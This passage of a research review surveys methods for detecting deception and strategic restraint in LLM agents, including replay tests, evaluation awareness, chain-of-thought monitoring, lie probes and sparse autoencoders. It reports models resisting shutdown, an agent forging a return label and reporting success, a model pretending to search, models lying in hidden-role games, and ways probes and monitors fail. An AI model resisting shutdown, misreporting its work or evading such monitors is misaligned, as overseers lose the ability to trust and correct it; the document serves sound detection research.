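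The same caution applies to several agents in one game. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight copies of a model discussed a budget for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then changed more than those of copies that hadn't talked. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each group of eight as one observation. Their main comparison used only eight groups that talked and five that didn't, but in one scenario every group that talked changed more than every group that didn't (p = 0.0008). A few runs can be enough if the effect is large, though this kind of test can't give a p-value below 0.1 with three runs per condition.

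Replays from a saved position are independent if each starts afresh. But 255 replays of one position show only how the agent behaves in that position. To support a broader claim, a researcher should replay many positions under both conditions and compare the two attack rates within each position.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models to classify transcripts. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large American companies scored higher than that company's older ones, so models released since may score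 even higher.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that detecting tests and behaving differently in them were mostly weakly related. But OpenAI says awareness has affected some results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

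Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't solve the problem. In 35 of the models that Nayan and colleagues studied, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

A restraint test compares a model's behavior in two conditions, so the model's awareness of being tested distorts the results most when one condition looks more like a test than the other. For example, a notice that an ally can no longer retaliate may look like bait. A separate copy of the model could rate how test-like each condition seems, and the researcher could rewrite them until the ratings match.

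### Opponents, prompts and new models

The choice of opponents also affects the result. Chupilkin also ran games with three agents instead of two, and the share with an attack rose from 65% to 81%. Some of that rise may be arithmetic. If each agent had an independent 41% chance of attacking, 65% of two-agent games and 79% of three-agent games would include an attack, even though no agent had become more aggressive. This arithmetic can't explain the change in Claude Sonnet, which went from no attacks to attacks in 30% of games. Tests that change the number of players should count attacks per agent and use several kinds of opponent.

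Prompts can create the behaviour a test is meant to detect, as aggressive prompts did with Mistral-Small in Diplomacy. *SchemeArena* (2026) switched possible causes of scheming on and off in five agents, and a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all of them. Demanding victory can also hide restraint. In Chupilkin's experiment, 96% of GPT-5's games had an attack, so no change could raise the rate much.

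An unclear instruction can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a setup in which models had seemed to resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when it was told explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over its task. Researchers should therefore repeat a restraint test with several prompts, including a neutral one that doesn't demand victory.

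Even a careful result may not hold for the next model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, which differed substantially in how often they resisted shutdown. Evaluators should therefore keep the saved positions and rerun the test on every new release.

### Using records from real deployments

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, shows how real records can replace invented scenarios. To predict how often a new model would misbehave after its release, they took ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A restraint test would instead keep the same model and change one fact in the record.

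Real records make a test much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. An edited record might stand out more, so researchers would need to measure the rate again.

Suppose a seller's agent has kept its price high in an online marketplace. A researcher could replay the decision with a notice that rivals' prices are locked until Monday. If the agent cuts its price more often, it was probably holding back because it expected rivals to match the cut. As a check, the researcher could replay the decision with a similar notice that rivals' product photos are locked, which should make little difference. For an agent that chooses between two vendors' work, the researcher could swap the vendors' names and reverse the order.

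Replays are harder when an agent uses tools, because it could send real orders or delete real files. Shah's software doesn't cover tools with real side effects. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' answers in coding tasks. The imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past tool answers and read-only network services. When it had these sources, a model trying to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without them, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. In the marketplace test, the simulated tools would also have to show rivals' prices as locked, or the agent could discover that the notice was false.

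The method can still underestimate how often a behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. Replays can also miss rare behaviour entirely. If an agent attacks once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including an attack.

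A marketplace operator could run this test without simulation by delaying rivals' price changes in randomly chosen product categories and seeing whether agents cut their prices more often there. The product category would be the unit of analysis, since sellers in the same category react to one another.

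## Detecting restraint from messages, reasoning and model internals

An observer can't always replay an agent's decision. A company may have only the logs of what its agent wrote and did, and a researcher who can run replays still has to choose which decisions are worth replaying. An agent's messages, moves, written reasoning and internal activity can all provide clues. But most methods for interpreting them are designed to detect lies, and an agent can hold back without lying.

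### Language before a betrayal

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), the forerunner of these methods, is a study of 249 online games of Diplomacy between people, with 145,000 messages. The researchers matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length, at a similar stage of the game. They used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim suspected nothing.

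Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than their victims and said less about future plans. A statistical model that used such cues distinguished friendships that ended in betrayal from those that lasted with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% by chance. As the attack approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite.

Language models may show different signs of deception than people do, or none. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which studies models' dialogue in the hidden-role game Werewolf, draws some of the cues it uses from research on people, but warns that this research doesn't validate them as measures of deception by models.

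### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used the board as well as the words. Their method, CTRL-D, relies on a part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do from a given position if the players give certain orders. It handles a message in four steps:

1. Translate the message into a proposal, meaning the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders it promises in return.
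2. Use Cicero to estimate what the recipient would have done without the proposal, and consider what the sender might do instead of keeping its promise.
3. Calculate three numbers, called bait, switch and edge.
4. Give these numbers and the text of the message to a neural network, which decides whether the message is deceptive.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises not to attack it. The table gives invented estimates of each player's share of the final score.

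| Italy | Austria | Italy's share | Austria's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Keeps its promise | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Follows its own plan | Keeps its promise | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Accepts | Breaks its promise | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Follows its own plan | Breaks its promise | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The bait is what Italy expects to gain by accepting if Austria is honest, 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. The switch is what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria breaks its promise, 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The edge is what a treacherous Austria gains from Italy's acceptance, 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08. When all three values are high, the recipient has a strong reason to accept but would lose a lot if betrayed, and the sender would gain a lot from the betrayal.

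The researchers trained and tested the method on 12 games in which human players had marked their own lies. The test set had 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies the method caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
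| Llama 3.1 8B, counting mismatches with Cicero's predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| An earlier neural network trained on the same games | 26.3% | 17.1% |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, so its true precision could be from about 75% to nearly 100%. In a second set of games, which included Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of CTRL-D's flags. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a current one might be a much stronger baseline.

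Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no specific orders for it to score. It would therefore miss a player who makes only vague promises of friendship.

Its one false alarm is the most interesting case for restraint. Germany made Russia an offer and kept its word, although it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. Germany may have been loyal, or it may have feared the response. Researchers could search for such cases by calculating how much a player would gain by breaking a promise instead of keeping it. For Austria, that gain is 0.28 − 0.22 = 0.06. Passing up a large gain may be strategic restraint, but it could also be a mistake or a habit, so researchers would still need to test the motive.

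### Alliances inferred from dialogue

Other researchers have tried to work out who is allied with whom. Kulkarni and colleagues took the position of an outside observer who can read every private conversation in a Diplomacy game. For each unit and each pair of players, their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the places that the two players mentioned.
2. A language model from Cicero predicts the unit's next order twice, first without the conversation and then with it.
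3. If the players are close enough to cooperate and mentioned a relevant place, a classifier uses the change in the prediction to decide whether they made an agreement.

For example, if the predicted chance that Italy's fleet will sail east rises from 10% to 80% once the model's input includes Italy's conversation with Austria, the two have probably agreed on that move.

The researchers had 140 games between people and labelled five by hand. Only 444 of 16,962 cases (2.6%) contained an agreement. On the part of this data reserved for testing, the full method had a precision of 63% and a recall of 48%. GPT-4o alone had nearly the same recall (47%) but a precision of only 26%.

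Kulkarni and colleagues scored how likely agreements were to hold, and tested the scores by comparing detected agreements with alternative agreements about the same units. Agreements that players kept ranked first 74% of the time, and those they broke 26%. However, more than a third of the agreements detected in the first test were false alarms, so some of the "broken" agreements had probably never existed. This would make the scores look better at predicting betrayal than they are.

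A map of agreements over time could show players targeting the leader if trailing players made more deals with each other as one player pulled ahead. It could also show which rival a beaten player was helping. But players can gang up on a leader without exchanging messages, and a deal alone doesn't show why two players made it.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can reveal the missing motive. Researchers who run games often ask for private notes too. In Chupilkin's games, for example, agents' notes showed them reasoning backwards from the final period. For studying delayed aggression, the most useful notes are those written before the attack, unlike Kimi-K2's diary entry about its army in Tuscany.

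Written reasoning can also be incomplete, since a model needn't write down everything that affects its choice. Casey and colleagues recorded private thoughts in Four Bridges, but they used messages, room choices and what the agent knew to decide whether it had been deceptive. The model wrote these thoughts in response to a prompt, knowing others would record them, and they would miss any deception it didn't put into words.

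Finding no written plan to attack is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose 40% of agents that are waiting to attack write this down, while 2% of other agents write something similar. Finding such a note then multiplies the odds that an agent is waiting to attack by 20, while finding none lowers those odds by only 39% (0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61).

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, including through their written reasoning (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

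### Probes

Researchers can also look inside a model. As it processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that known lies score high and honest statements score low, then apply the probe to new text.

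Probes detected deception well in early tests. In a 2025 study described in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions and on role-play, then tested them on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the probe ranked every deceptive example above every honest one.

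Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave eight existing probes a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role. Many of the probes did poorly, especially when true and false answers followed the same role-playing prompt.

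Many probes meant to detect truth were measuring something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that measures whether an answer follows instructions will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. Every existing probe failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts, including examples in which answers conflicted with instructions.

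This weakness matters in games, where a player who lies to win may be doing what its prompt asks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar failure in a model rewarded in training for answering falsely. Probes fitted only on compliant behaviour ranked true and false almost completely backwards. The information was still inside the model, because probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive behaviour separated true from false perfectly.

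### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model typically labels each feature with a short description, such as "deception and betrayal". In principle, an observer could monitor features with suspicious labels.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler. Each model received an invented transcript that ended with the other players demanding to know its team. The model led the hidden team, so an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

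In a Gemma model, most features labelled as related to deception stayed inactive during these lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features up or down didn't stop the lying, though the same technique could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

A second experiment looked more promising. Without using labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues could separate responses in which a Llama model traded on inside information from those in which it refused. But the method may have picked up the difference between trading and refusing rather than dishonesty. Making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the most distinctive features concerned trading and securities regulation.

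Later work gives little reason to prefer these features to ordinary activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two in Gemma-2-27B and found that the features were not clearly better for detecting deception. Casey and colleagues could eliminate deception in Qwen3.6-27B by altering its activations, so models do seem to carry usable information about honesty, but the automatic labels often fail to identify it.

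### Restraint without lies

Even a perfect lie detector would miss much of the relevant behaviour. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection, using only Llama 3.2 agents. Of the statements that a judge model classified as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Agents in Four Bridges also rarely lied as long as nobody suspected them of having secret knowledge.

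A lie detector has no statement to check when an agent hides its strength by leaving territory unclaimed and saying nothing. An agent that waits without a stated plan is just as hard to catch, because it may keep every promise until an opportunity appears, and may have meant each one when it made it.

Silence is easier to judge when an agent owes someone a report. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports to users with records of what the agents had seen and done. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own label file, sent that under the original name and reported success. The method also counts a report as deceptive if it appears complete but omits an important fact the agent already knew. That standard suits an agent reporting to its principal, but a competitor has no duty to tell its rivals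 how strong it is.

| Dynamic | Scoring proposals | Inferring alliances | Written reasoning | Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-targeting | No | Yes, if rivals make deals against the leader | Yes, if the agent gives its reason | No, an open attack needs no lie |
| Threat concealment | Only through a false offer | No | Yes, if the agent writes down its plan | Only if it lies about its strength or intentions |
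| Delayed aggression | Only when it makes an offer it may break | Shows the alliance, but not the plan to end it | Yes, if the plan predates the attack | Only if it makes a promise it doesn't mean |
| Kingmaking | No | Shows whom a beaten player helps | Yes, if the agent explains its choice | No, unless it lies about its choice |

Researchers could instead train a probe to detect restraint itself. They would replay decisions without the threat of retaliation and label each one by whether removing the threat made the agent attack or made no difference. The examples would have to come from many positions and games, or the probe might learn to recognise a particular board.

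### When the behaviour is rare

If few interactions contain the behaviour, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 interactions involve threat concealment, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 160 interactions correctly and 490 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 160 | 40 | 200 |
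| No concealment | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, or 24.6%. In general,

precision = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of interactions that contain the behaviour. If half the interactions involved concealment, the same detector would be right in 94% of its flags. A precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore be very misleading about real use.

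The Diplomacy results show how much the false-alarm rate matters. When Llama judged messages directly, it caught 44 lies but wrongly flagged 412 true messages. If lies made up 2% of messages instead of 8%, its precision would fall from 9.5% to about 2.4%. CTRL-D's precision would still be about 82%, although that estimate is based on a single false alarm.

False alarms also accumulate. If an honest agent has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged in each interaction, it has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 interactions. A company that suspended every flagged agent would therefore suspend most of its honest agents by the time each had completed 20 interactions.

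Running a second, equally accurate detector on the 650 flagged interactions would keep 128 of the 160 correct flags and about 25 of the 490 false ones, raising precision to 84%. But the two checks together would miss 72 of the 200 real cases, and the improvement depends on the detectors making different mistakes. Two probes trained on the same lies may well share their errors. Replaying the flagged decisions with one fact changed would be a more independent check, and would require 650 cases instead of 10,000.
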